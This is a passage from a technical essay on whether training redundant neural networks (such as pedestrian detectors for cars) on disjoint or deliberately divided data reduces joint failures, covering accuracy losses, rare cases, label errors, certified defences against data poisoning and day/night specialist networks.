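|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 250 parts | 99.18% | 83.86% | 93.18% (with noise) |
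| SVHN, 250 parts | 92.80% | 83.18% | 87.79% (with noise) |
| ImageNet, average over several numbers of shards | 76.15% | not available | about 57% |

The MNIST teachers had about 240 images each and made 20 times as many errors as the network trained on all the data. The SVHN teachers had about ten times as many images each and made 2.3 times as many errors as their full-data network. On ImageNet, the networks' combined vote was 18.76 points less accurate than one network trained on everything, and averaging their probabilities instead recovered only 1.68 points. *Machine Unlearning* attributes the drop in accuracy to having too few images of each class per shard. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so with 20 shards each shard gets about 64 of them. On simpler tasks, including MNIST and SVHN, accuracy dropped by more than 5 points once there were more than about 20 shards.

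Both studies report average accuracy and the accuracy of a vote, but not how often two particular networks fail together. They compare the group with a single network, whereas a developer of redundant channels would compare it with a group in which every network is trained on all the data. That group would probably be more accurate than the single network, in which case the figures understate how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data.

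PATE gives some indirect evidence about joint failures. Its 250 teachers had no training images in common. If their errors were independent, a vote among networks that are each right 84% of the time would almost never be wrong. Papernot and colleagues trained a single "student" network on some of the teachers' answers, and they note that it was more accurate than the vote, with or without the noise. The student was right on 98.00% of digits and 90.66% of house numbers, so the vote without noise must have been wrong on at least roughly 2% of digits and 9% of house numbers. In each of those cases at least half of the teachers were wrong, because some wrong answer had at least as many votes as the right one.

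A milder way to vary the data is the bootstrap, which draws N examples at random, with replacement, from a set of N. Some examples repeat, and on average a sample contains 63% of the originals. At β = 0.3, having fewer distinct examples would alone raise a network's error by about 15%. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) therefore trained every network on all the data and varied only the starting weights and the order of the examples, which was enough for good performance.

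Later comparisons mostly agree. In eight regression tests in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), a group of networks trained on bootstrap samples had errors 3% to 38% larger than a group trained on the full data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that a bootstrapped group can be worse than a single network trained on all the data. *The More the Merrier?* (2024) found a smaller difference. Groups of two to four models trained on the whole dataset were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than groups trained on subsets, and with four models, training on subsets was slightly more accurate. Training on subsets also used about 46% less energy.

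All of these figures describe combined predictions, and a combined prediction can improve while the errors that all the networks share stay the same. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) addresses more directly what separate data add. It divides the uncertainty of a group of networks into a part due to the randomness of training and a part due to which data the networks saw, and finds that the first part is larger. If the same holds for failures, a developer can get much of the available variety from different random seeds, without giving any network less data.

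### Rare cases

Suppose a pool of 2 million images contains 200 with a wheelchair user. After an even split, each network trains on 100 of them. For illustration, assume the error on any kind of image is n^(−0.4), where n is the number of training examples of that kind. The error for wheelchair users then rises from 12% to 16%, and the error for a common kind of pedestrian with nearly 2 million examples rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. The proportional increase is the same, but the split adds about 4 misses per 100 wheelchair users and 1 per 1,000 pedestrians of the common kind.

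The effect on the pair can be even larger. For wheelchair users, the squared difficulty, which sets the joint failure rate for separate runs of one process, rises from 1.4% to 2.5%. A split might still help, because sharing data adds variance to the 1.4%, and that variance is probably large when so much depends on which 200 images the cars happened to record.

The power law may also not hold for small datasets. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) describes a small-data region at the start of the learning curve, where a network does no better than guessing from how common each answer is. In the plant experiment, the power law began at around 900 images. Splitting 200 examples into two sets of 100 could put both networks below such a threshold.

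A random split may not give each network 100 images, either. If the 200 images show only five people, and the developers keep each drive whole so that near-copies don't reach both networks, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one network gets no images of wheelchair users.

Average error understates the effect of a split on less common driving. Naumann and colleagues' dataset was 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Halving the 8,192 hours raised the average error by 2.4 cm, but raised the error in lane changes by 4 cm and in turns by 6 cm. Only 5% of the driving was on snow or ice and 9% at night. If those conditions were unrelated, about 37 hours combined them, and each half would have about 18. To measure the effect of a split, a developer therefore needs a learning curve for each important condition. *How much data do you need?* (2024) develops such methods, which predict the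 data requirement separately for each class.

### Buying the data back

A developer can avoid the loss by labelling more images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a person needs 5 minutes to draw boxes around the objects in an image and up to 90 minutes to mark every pixel. At 2019 German wages of 9.19 to 15 euros an hour, labelling one image costs between 0.78 and 22.50 euros. Giving two networks a million images each, instead of a million to share, would add between 780,000 and 22.5 million euros.

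A developer who buys a second dataset still has to decide whether to split the data. With two million images in total, the developer can train both networks on all of them, and the same break-even rule applies to the larger pool. The extra images improve the pair either way. A second dataset clearly favors separation only if the networks couldn't have shared it, for example because computing power limits how many images each can use or because two companies own the data.

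Driving networks like those of Naumann and colleagues don't need this kind of labelling, since the correct answer is the path the car took. The costs are for driving, storage and training, and the returns diminish quickly. Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving on their 8,192-hour result by 1% would take another 4,000 hours, by 3% about 29,000 hours and by 5% about 273,000 hours. Their earlier predictions had mostly been too optimistic.

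Buying only rare cases is far more efficient. Replacing the wheelchair images that each network lost takes 200 new ones, which cost between 155 and 4,500 euros to label. The main expense is finding them, because only 1 image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair, so people or software must search 2 million images. The search is probably still worthwhile. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding random ones did.

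### Partial separation

Developers can also give up some of the separation to recover accuracy. The simplest way is to let both networks train on a share s of the pool and divide the rest. Each network then has a fraction (1+s)/2 of the images. With β = 0.3, this gives:

| Share of the pool that both networks use | Each network has | Rise in each network's error | Fall in ρ needed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
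| 0% | 50% | 23% | 19% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 15% | 13% |
| 50% | 75% | 9% | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 3% | 3% |

A harmful image, such as one with a wrong label, reaches both networks with probability s. Developers can choose which images go into the common part, and rare cases are the natural candidates because losing them would hurt each network most. Both networks would then train on all 200 wheelchair images. However, any labelling mistakes in those images would also affect both networks, on cases where both are already weak. It therefore makes sense to check the labels of the common images more carefully than the rest.

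Overlap also makes testing harder. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) discusses training each network on everything except its own held-out part. All the other networks have then trained on that part, so no image in the pool is new to the whole group. For this reason, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline brain tumours, could not use disagreement among its five networks with overlapping training sets as a clean measure of uncertainty. It instead trained three more networks with different seeds on a single split, and each run took about 29 hours. Counting joint failures requires a test set that neither network has trained on, which leaves fewer images for training.

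Another option is to share unlabelled images and keep the labelled ones separate. Cars record far more images than people can label, and a network can learn a good deal about how streets look without labels. The PATE student, for example, had 9,000 images of digits, only 100 of them labelled by the teachers' vote, and classified 98% of test images correctly. The average teacher, trained on only about 240 correctly labelled images, classified 84% correctly. Some of the difference is due to the student's training method. Labelling mistakes and guidelines can stay separate, but the networks again share the places, cameras and dates of the unlabelled recordings, along with any gaps in those recordings.

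Starting both networks from one pretrained model also recovers accuracy. *Machine Unlearning* took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted separate copies to ten shards of CIFAR-100 that each had at most 60 images per class. The copies' combined vote was only about 4 points less accurate than a single network adapted with all the data, and the right answer was among the vote's top five classes almost as often. However, both networks may then be unable to distinguish inputs that the pretrained model cannot.

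Starting weights also affect how accurate a group of networks is. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) trained networks on disjoint halves of CIFAR from the same random starting weights. Every mixture of two such networks' weights worked about as well as the networks themselves, so training had led them to closely related solutions. Groups of networks that started from different weights were more accurate than groups made from these mixtures. Developers who use separate data should therefore at least give each network its own starting weights, which takes no extra effort.

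## Which faults in data and labels stay inside one network?

Suppose one car in the fleet recorded for a whole day with a dirty lens. If only network A trains on that day's images, the fault can make A worse at finding pedestrians, but it doesn't affect network B, which may still find the people A misses. A wrong rule in a shared labelling guideline affects both networks, however the developers divide the images.

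The dirty lens spoiled a limited set of images, but a wrong rule affects every image it applies to. Disjoint training data keep a fault inside one network if the fault affects a limited set of examples and the developers give that whole set to one network.

| Fault | Networks it reaches if developers split single frames at random | What would keep it inside one network |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's slip on one frame | One | The split itself |
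| A drive with a dirty lens | Both | Assigning whole drives |
| A batch of labels that a supplier got wrong or an attacker poisoned | Both | Assigning whole batches |
| A type of road user missing from the recordings | Both | Separate collection |
| A wrong rule in the guideline | Both | A second guideline |
| A type of person that the auto-labeller misses | Both | A second auto-labeller with different weaknesses |

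Splitting the data frame by frame can spread a fault to both networks when the developers could have kept it in one. If a supplier mislabels a batch of 1,000 frames, a random split sends about 500 of them to each network.

### A guarantee against a few bad examples

Disjoint training data come with a mathematical guarantee for faults in single examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method for protecting classifiers against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to change what the trained network does. The method has four steps.

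1. Divide the training images into k parts, using only the image itself to decide where it goes. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values and take the remainder after division by k. Adding, deleting or reordering other images then never moves it to a different part.
2. Train one network on each part. The same part must always produce the same network, so the developers sort the images and fix the random seed.
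3. Give a new image to all k networks and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.
4. Measure the gap between the winner and its closest rival. Inserting or removing one training image changes one part, and so at most one network and one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival narrows the gap by two.

If the winner has n₁ votes and its closest rival n₂, the answer therefore stays the same for up to

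⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

insertions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the rival would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the old version and inserting a new one.

Suppose nine networks vote on an image, and seven answer "pedestrian" and two answer "no pedestrian". The gap is five votes, so the guarantee covers two bad examples. In the worst case, they change two votes and "pedestrian" still wins five to four. A third bad example could reverse the result.

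The developers don't need to know which examples are bad, or whether there are any. As long as there are no more than two, the vote is guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without them. The vote can still be wrong, since it will miss the pedestrian if most of the networks would have missed her after training on clean data.

The OR rule for two networks is the same kind of vote, with ties counted as "pedestrian". If A and B both detect a pedestrian, no single bad example can make the car miss her, because it can affect only one network. If both correctly report an empty road, one bad example can be enough to cause a false alarm. Disjoint data therefore protect the pair against misses but not against false alarms. The reverse is true if both networks must agree before the car brakes.

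This depends on nothing else leaking between the parts of the training data. Levine and Feizi found such a leak in the published training code they started from. The code rescaled images with averages calculated from the whole training set, even when a network trained on only a small subset. They changed it to calculate the averages separately for each subset.

The method's main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and for which the guarantee covers a given number of changes. The table shows how many changes the method can tolerate before certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB has 39,209 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

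| Task and number of parts | One network right | Vote right | Changes tolerated at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits, 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

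With k networks, the guarantee can never cover more than k/2 changes. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each network with fewer images, and the loss of accuracy described in the previous section soon outweighs the gain. With 50 parts, each traffic-sign network has about 780 images, or 18 per class. With 100 parts, the networks are so weak that their votes spread over more classes and the gaps between vote counts shrink.

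Levine and Feizi also tried a version that protects only against wrong labels. Every network uses all the images without their labels, plus the labels from its own part. On traffic signs with 50 parts, the vote was right on 97.1% of images instead of 89.2%, and the guarantee covered 25 wrong labels, the most that 50 networks allow. With 400 parts, the vote was right on 95.8% and the guarantee covered 176 wrong labels. Developers who trust the recordings and distrust only the labels can give up much less accuracy by separating just the labels.

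These numbers are small compared with ordinary labelling errors. The 176 labels are 0.45% of the traffic-sign data, whereas *ReMlX* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and that wrong or missing labels affect 33% of Udacity's driving dataset and 70% of Lyft's. A system with two or three channels gets a guarantee against only one bad example. The method is useful against an attacker who can plant a few examples, but it cannot certify a dataset with the usual rate of mistakes.

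*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee. It lets each part of the data train several networks in a planned pattern and proves that the vote can then tolerate more bad examples. A proof therefore needs only a known limit on how many networks one example can reach, so the networks' training data can overlap. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, where an attacker trains a network to react to a hidden pattern, if the attacker can plant them only by poisoning training data.

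*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n examples to get an input right, the largest number of bad examples that a dataset of N examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, voting among networks trained on disjoint data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

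The proof in step 4 makes the worst-case assumption that one bad example always changes a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information about each network to calculate how well it withstands wrong labels. When the networks were already robust, dividing the training data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than dividing it into very many. That is encouraging for systems with few channels, but the exact calculation works only for very wide networks and covers only wrong labels.

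### Experiments with spoiled training data

To test the effect of faulty training data, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, mislabelled, repeated or deleted randomly chosen training images. They then trained seven networks of different design and took a majority vote. All seven trained on the same faulty dataset, so the experiment shows how well different designs withstand a shared fault, but it does not measure what separate data add.

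| Training data | CIFAR-10, best single network | CIFAR-10, vote | Traffic signs, best single network | Traffic signs, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.8% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| 30% repeated | 84.6% | 86.9% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| 30% deleted | 79.4% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| 30% mislabelled | 72.7% | 79.9% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

With clean data, the vote was less accurate than the best single network. With 30% of the labels wrong, it was more accurate than the best single network by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 3 points on traffic signs. On traffic signs, deleting 30% of the images reduced the vote's accuracy more than mislabelling 30% of them.

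Random mislabelling did not make the networks fail in the same way. In one example, with 30% of the labels wrong, four of the seven networks still recognised a 70 km/h speed limit sign. With 50% wrong, four networks misread it, but each gave a different answer, so a system that compares outputs could notice the problem. Voting remained at least comparable to the most resilient single network until 80% of the labels were wrong.

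The same research group's *ReMlX* experiments used more realistic label errors. Chan and colleagues estimated which traffic signs people confuse, using software that finds likely labelling mistakes, and swapped labels in that pattern. They chose the best group of three networks and counted how many of the three were right on each test image.

| Networks right | Clean labels | 30% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
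| All three | 79% | 58% |
| Two | 15% | 24% |
| One | 3% | 12% |
| None | 1% | 4% |

These are shares of test images, and they don't add up to 100% because of rounding. Mislabelling raised the share of images on which all three networks failed from about 1% to 4%. The counts imply that the average network was wrong on about 8% of images with clean labels and 20% with faulty ones. If the networks had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on about 0.05% of images with clean labels and 0.8% with faulty ones. Although joint failures rose, many of the errors that the wrong labels added fell on different images in different networks.

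*ReMlX* also compared ways of combining three networks. At high fault rates, combining networks of the same design, each trained on a random sample of the faulty data, worked better than a majority vote among different designs trained on all of it. The random samples overlap, so a bad label can still reach several networks, but of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing separate data. A method that gave more weight to networks relying on different parts of the image did better still.

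In *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, a thesis from the same group, Chan concludes that majority voting was the most resilient of the techniques compared. But none of these injected faults left out a whole category or applied a wrong rule to every image of one kind. They were scattered over the data, so they are more like the individual errors that splitting the data can confine to one network than like mistakes in a labeling guideline.

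### How networks copy label errors

Nakkiran and Bansal showed that systematic errors behave differently. They labelled the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 as either "animal" or "object" and then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". They trained a network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects and classified other animals nearly normally, although it was trained without any "cat" label.

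A classifier that always chose the most probable label would instead call every cat "animal" if 70% of cats carried that label. It would make no mistakes until more than half of the labels were wrong. In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. The network's error rate on new images of that class rose roughly in line with the rate of wrong labels rather than jumping at 50%.

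Feature calibration is the conjecture that, within certain groups of images, a network gives each answer about as often as that answer appears in the group's training labels. The groups must be ones that the same kind of network could learn to tell apart from the same number of examples. For example, AlexNet, an older network, is right on only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs and often confuses dog breeds, but it calls 20.9% of dogs terriers, compared with the 22.4% that are terriers.

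Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The training image most similar to a new cat is usually a cat, but it has the wrong label 30% of the time. Neural networks are more complicated, and the result failed for a simple fully connected network that could not distinguish cats from dogs even with correct labels. It also failed for a network whose training stopped before it had fitted the wrong labels.

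With feature calibration, we can work out when two networks copy the same mistake. Suppose networks A and B train on different images labelled by different teams, and each team fails to mark 30% of the electric scooter riders. Each network then misses about 30% of riders. How often both miss the same rider depends on which riders the annotators left out.

| Riders left out by the annotators | One network misses | Both networks miss |
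|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% of riders in clear view and 50% of the rest, in equal numbers | 30% | 13% |
| All seated riders, who make up 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the top row, the two teams make independent slips, so every rider has the same difficulty, θ = 0.3, and both networks miss a given rider with probability 0.3², or 9%. This assumes that the slips affect different inputs in the two networks, as they would with nearest-neighbour classifiers. In the middle row, the probability is the average of 0.1² and 0.5². In the bottom row, both teams follow a guideline that classes a seated scooter as a vehicle. Seated riders are easy to recognise, so each network learns to miss all of them and find everyone else. The second network therefore adds nothing, even though the two share no training images.

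The error in the guideline raises the joint miss rate only if it concerns something a network can recognise. Suppose the annotators watch video and skip riders who get off a few seconds later. A network that works on single frames cannot pick out those riders, so the conjecture predicts that it misses about 30% of all riders instead, and the joint miss rate falls back to 9%. Most labelling rules concern visible things such as posture, vehicles and how much of a person shows, which a network can usually learn.

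The same reasoning shows why developers should keep a faulty batch together. Suppose the pool shows 5,000 scooter riders, and one supplier's batch leaves 1,000 of them unmarked at random. If the developers split the batch evenly between networks A and B, each trains on 2,500 riders with 500 unmarked. Each then misses 20% of riders, and they miss 4% in common. If A gets the whole batch and still trains on 2,500 riders, the batch makes A miss 40% of riders and B none, so the pair catches every rider. A does much worse in tests, but the average miss rate of the two networks is still 20%.

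A network that averages out its labels instead of copying them would tolerate random labeling errors even at a rate of 30%, and both channels would detect the rider. It would still learn the guideline's wrong rule about seated scooters. Careful training can therefore reduce, without a split, the same faults that a random split confines best, but it doesn't correct a wrong guideline.

### Separate annotators and separate guidelines

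Some labelling guidelines exclude recognisable groups of people. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, counts upright people as targets, including cyclists and skaters. It treats people sitting or lying down as distractors, and scoring ignores whether a tracker finds them. That may be reasonable for comparing trackers, but if a developer trained two car networks on the same targets, both could fail to detect a person lying on the road, and a test under the same rules would not penalise either.

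In *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets and DNN-based detection*, Chan, Li and colleagues at the University of Warwick looked for errors in existing driving annotations, wrote three sets of improved annotation criteria and compared the resulting labels using three detectors. They concluded that wrong annotations harm what the networks learn and how well they perform. They also acknowledged that parts of their criteria are arbitrary. The main reason to write a second annotation guideline is that two teams can make such arbitrary choices differently.

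The boundary between pedestrians and riders shows how far a second guideline can help. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) describes a widely used rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. The rule settles how to label a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, but it fails if the photograph doesn't show the feet. One guideline could always count people whose feet aren't visible as riders, and another could always count them as pedestrians. But no finite list of rules covers every case, and annotators start to forget the rules if there are too many.

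If the car brakes for pedestrians and riders alike, a disagreement over whether a person is a pedestrian or a rider is harmless. The dangerous labeling rules are those that decide whether to mark a person at all. A second labeling guideline helps only if its writers decide those cases themselves, because a team that copies the industry's usual rules also copies their gaps.

Separate annotators who use the same guideline make independent slips, but they still face the same unclear images. Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity by asking annotators whether an object is a human being. They can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If n people answer, and n? of them can't tell, the ambiguity is

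α = 1 − 2(1 − n?/n) × |share of "yes" among the definite answers − ½|

α is 0 for a unanimous "yes" and 1 for an even split. Suppose six of ten people answer "yes", two answer "no" and two can't tell. The share of definite answers is 0.8, and the share of "yes" among them is 0.75, which is 0.25 away from an even split. α is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.6.

The study used EuroCity Persons, a dataset of people in street scenes. Its published labels don't record disagreements between annotators, so Schwirten and colleagues used a trained model to estimate how annotators would have answered. They cite earlier work showing that these estimates are accurate. If so, disagreement is largely a property of the image, and two separate labelling teams will have trouble with the same people in the images. The evidence is indirect, and two of the four researchers, including Schwirten, work for an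 annotation company.

The same arithmetic applies to labels as to networks on hard inputs. If 40% of annotators would leave out a half-hidden pedestrian, the probability that two separate teams both leave her out is 16%. For a pedestrian whom only 1% would leave out, it is 0.01%. Separate teams therefore remove nearly all the shared mistakes on clear images but a much smaller share on unclear ones, where the networks are also weakest.

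A decision about unclear images can become a common cause. Schwirten and colleagues trained one pedestrian detector on all the labels and another without the most ambiguous people, those with α of at least 0.65. The second detector made fewer false detections and did better overall, but it was worse on the subset with heavily hidden pedestrians. The most ambiguous people are often heavily hidden, so removing them also removed many of the examples a detector needs for such cases. If both teams remove these people to save money, both networks become weaker on pedestrians behind parked cars, but if only one team does, the other network still learns from those examples.

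Two networks can have separate labels without having separate images. *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (2022) describes a project in which trained annotators relabelled 80,000 images from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs whose categories include people, cars and traffic lights. In the same way, developers could have two teams label every driving image from scratch, each with its own guideline, and train A on one set of labels and B on the other. Both networks would train on every image, and one team's slip or bad rule would affect only one network. Labelling would cost twice as much, and gaps in the recordings would still affect both networks. Levine and Feizi's results with shared images and separate labels suggest that accuracy would suffer little.

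### When one model writes the labels

Labeling by hand is slow, so developers often leave some of it to a trained model. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) used people to draw the boxes around pedestrians, but a program, MMPose, to mark the positions of their limbs. Two teams could divide this dataset so that they shared no images, and their networks would still learn body posture from the same program's labels.

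Chan and colleagues remarked in their 2021 study, but did not test, that a labelling model's errors carry over into the dataset as wrong labels. Feature calibration suggests that a model that fails on people in wheelchairs will fail on all those who look alike to it, whereas a tired annotator overlooks one now and then. Auto-labelling can therefore replace scattered, independent errors with a single systematic error that both networks learn.

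Using two auto-labellers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each fails to mark 2% of pedestrians, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Both then miss 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02², or about 1%, of pedestrians. If A and B each copy their own labeller's mistakes, both networks miss that 1%, in addition to any errors they make themselves. Two labellers trained on the same public dataset, or adapted from the same pretrained model, may well have a correlation that high.

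If reviewers check automatic labels only by correcting the boxes the model proposes, they never look for the pedestrians it failed to mark. Someone has to search a sample of the raw images without seeing the model's labels and count how many pedestrians both labellers missed.

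## Can data be divided so that the networks are weak in different places?

A random split gives both networks the same mixture of scenes, so whatever is hard for network A tends to be hard for network B. In a designed split, the developers choose which scenes each network gets. A could train on images from Munich and B on images from Madrid. The developers could also divide the data by weather, by time of day or, if two groups of cars carry different lenses, by camera fleet. Or they can have a program sort the images into clusters of similar scenes and give each network different clusters. This method needs no records of place or weather, but the clusters may not match any condition an engineer could name.

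Dividing the data is meant to make the inputs that are hard for network A easy for network B, so that the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is negative. A random split can't do that, because both halves go through the same process.

### A day network and a night network

Suppose half of all driving happens by day and half at night. Network A trains only on day images and network B only on night images. Each fails on 1% of inputs in its own condition and 10% in the other. Within each condition, they fail independently.

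| | By day | At night | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| B fails | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Both fail, if each fails independently on 1% in both conditions | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The covariance is negative, as the developers intended. Each network fails on 5.5% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.30%. They fail together on only 0.1%, which gives a ρ of about −0.04. But the pair in the last row, with ρ = 0, fails together a tenth as often. In every condition, one of the specialised networks is outside its training data, so their joint failure rate is 1% × 10% instead of 1% × 1%. The correlation became negative because each network got worse in half of its driving.

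The last row favours the general networks, since each may need the whole pool to reach a 1% failure rate. If the developers want disjoint data, a random split gives each network half of the day images and half of the night images. With a learning-curve exponent of 0.3, each network then fails on 1.23% of inputs, and both fail together on 0.015%. The specialised pair still fails together nearly seven times as often.

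Assuming that errors are independent within a condition is optimistic for either kind of pair. Let s be the share of the night network's errors at night that the day network repeats, and suppose the same share applies by day with the roles reversed. The specialised pair then fails together on 1% × s of inputs. Two networks trained on random halves of the data, which repeat a share t of each other's errors, fail together on 1.23% × t. The specialised pair is better if s is less than 1.23t. With t = 62%, the value for Gottschalk and colleagues' letters, s has to be below 76%, so the day network must be right on at least about a quarter of the night images that the night network gets wrong. This is possible if the night network fails because of a quirk it learned from headlights and reflections, but if it fails because the camera recorded almost nothing, the day network will fail too.

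Even a designed split that reduces joint failures has drawbacks. If B's computer breaks down at night, the car continues with a network that misses 1 pedestrian in 10 instead of 1 in 100. The specialised networks also disagree more often, with exactly one of them wrong on 10.8% of inputs, compared with about 2% for the independent general pair. If false alarms follow the same pattern, braking whenever either network reports a pedestrian would cause over five times as many needless stops.

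### Detectors trained on day or night images

The example assumes that each network is best in the condition it trained on. *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced a large driving dataset recorded mostly in the United States, reports an experiment that contradicts this. The researchers trained the same object detector design on sets of 30,000 images taken in daytime, taken at other times of day, or chosen at random. They measured average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects, places its boxes more accurately and reports fewer objects that aren't there.

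| Training images | AP by day | AP at other times |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 from daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| 30,000 from other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| 30,000 at random | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained without daytime images did slightly better by day than in the conditions it was trained on. Outside daytime, it also did worse than the detector trained on the random mix, even though that detector presumably saw far fewer night images. Perhaps objects are easier to learn from well-lit pictures, and much of what a detector learns from them also helps in the dark.

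Dividing the data by scene gave an even less useful specialist. A detector trained on city streets scored 29.5 in the city and 26.5 elsewhere. One trained on the other scenes scored 24.9 in the city and 24.3 elsewhere, so it was weaker than the city detector even in the kinds of scene it had trained on.

If lower AP means more failures, both detectors in each designed pair fail more often in the same condition, so the covariance between conditions is still positive. It is proportional to the product of the two detectors' drops in score, which is 7.0 × 0.6 for the day and night specialists and 3.5 × 3.5 for two general detectors trained on random mixes. The designed split therefore cuts this part of the covariance to about a third, but outside daytime both specialists are weaker than either general detector. *BDD100K* reports only AP, not how often two detectors miss the same object, so the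 net effect on joint misses is unknown.

Where the training data comes from also matters. *BDD100K* compared segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or sky, trained on its own American images with ones trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from German cities. The networks performed much worse on the dataset they had not been trained on. The Cityscapes network failed to recognise American traffic signs and made errors even on the sky. A developer who trained network A in Germany and network B in the United States would have little redundancy for traffic signs on an American road.

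### Networks trained on different collections

The strongest evidence that different training data can move a network's weak spots comes from networks that classify everyday photographs. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) collected or trained 82 image classifiers and compared them with ResNet-50, a standard network with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They grouped the classifiers by whether their training differed from ResNet-50's only in the starting weights, or in settings such as the learning rate, the architecture, the training objective, or the dataset. Most comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in quality would not distort the results.

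For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model classified correctly. The count rose in the order just listed and was highest for models trained on different datasets. The most different model, ALIGN-ZS, learned to match images with text and classified ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. It was right on 75.5% of images, and the two models' combined prediction was right on 83.4%. A combined prediction is rarely right when both models are wrong, so both were wrong on at most about 16.6% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5.8%.

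The classes on which each model did better are more relevant to dividing data deliberately. CLIP-S, another model trained on images and text, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture also specialised, but not in particular groups of classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP-S specialised in this way because its dataset was collected separately. They can't be sure, because the pairs with the least similar errors usually differed in training objective as well as data.

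These models also differ from the day and night specialists in that nobody divided a fixed pool of data to make them. Some trained on collections far larger than ImageNet, so they could be strong in different places without being very weak anywhere.

The random split looks poor by comparison. When Doran and Reif trained two digit classifiers on random halves of their images, the pair's combined answers were right on 99.57%, 99.50% and 99.57% of test images for three versions of the network. Single networks trained on all the images had reached 99.58%, 99.51% and 99.61%. The two half-data networks together were about as accurate as one full-data network, but took twice as much computation to run. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a version of ResNet-50 that was right on 76.2% of photographs with a version of CLIP-S that was right on only 63.3%, and the combination was right on 77.7%. The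 much weaker network still helped because its errors were different. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and digits leave little room for improvement.

*NV-DNN* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) applied N-version programming to neural networks, varying the training, the network design and the data. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, independent training data reduced the networks' shared faults the most. This agrees with Gottschalk and colleagues' finding that only the data noticeably changed ρ. But neither dataset can be divided by weather, street or time of day.

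When two classifiers disagree, their combined prediction usually follows the more confident one, whereas an OR rule can ignore confidence. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to adjust the models' confidence to get the best results from combining them. ResNet-50 and CLIP-S each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right. A day network on a dark road may not show this pattern. If it confidently detects objects that aren't there, the OR rule makes the car stop needlessly for each one. The developers could switch the day network off after sunset, but then the car has only one working channel at night.

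### Different inputs are not different training data

Some research on "diverse data" for redundant networks does not vary the training data. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, lists training data as a possible source of diversity, but says that developers in practice use all available data to make the best single model. He therefore trained all his models on the same data and varied the algorithm, the network architecture or the test images.

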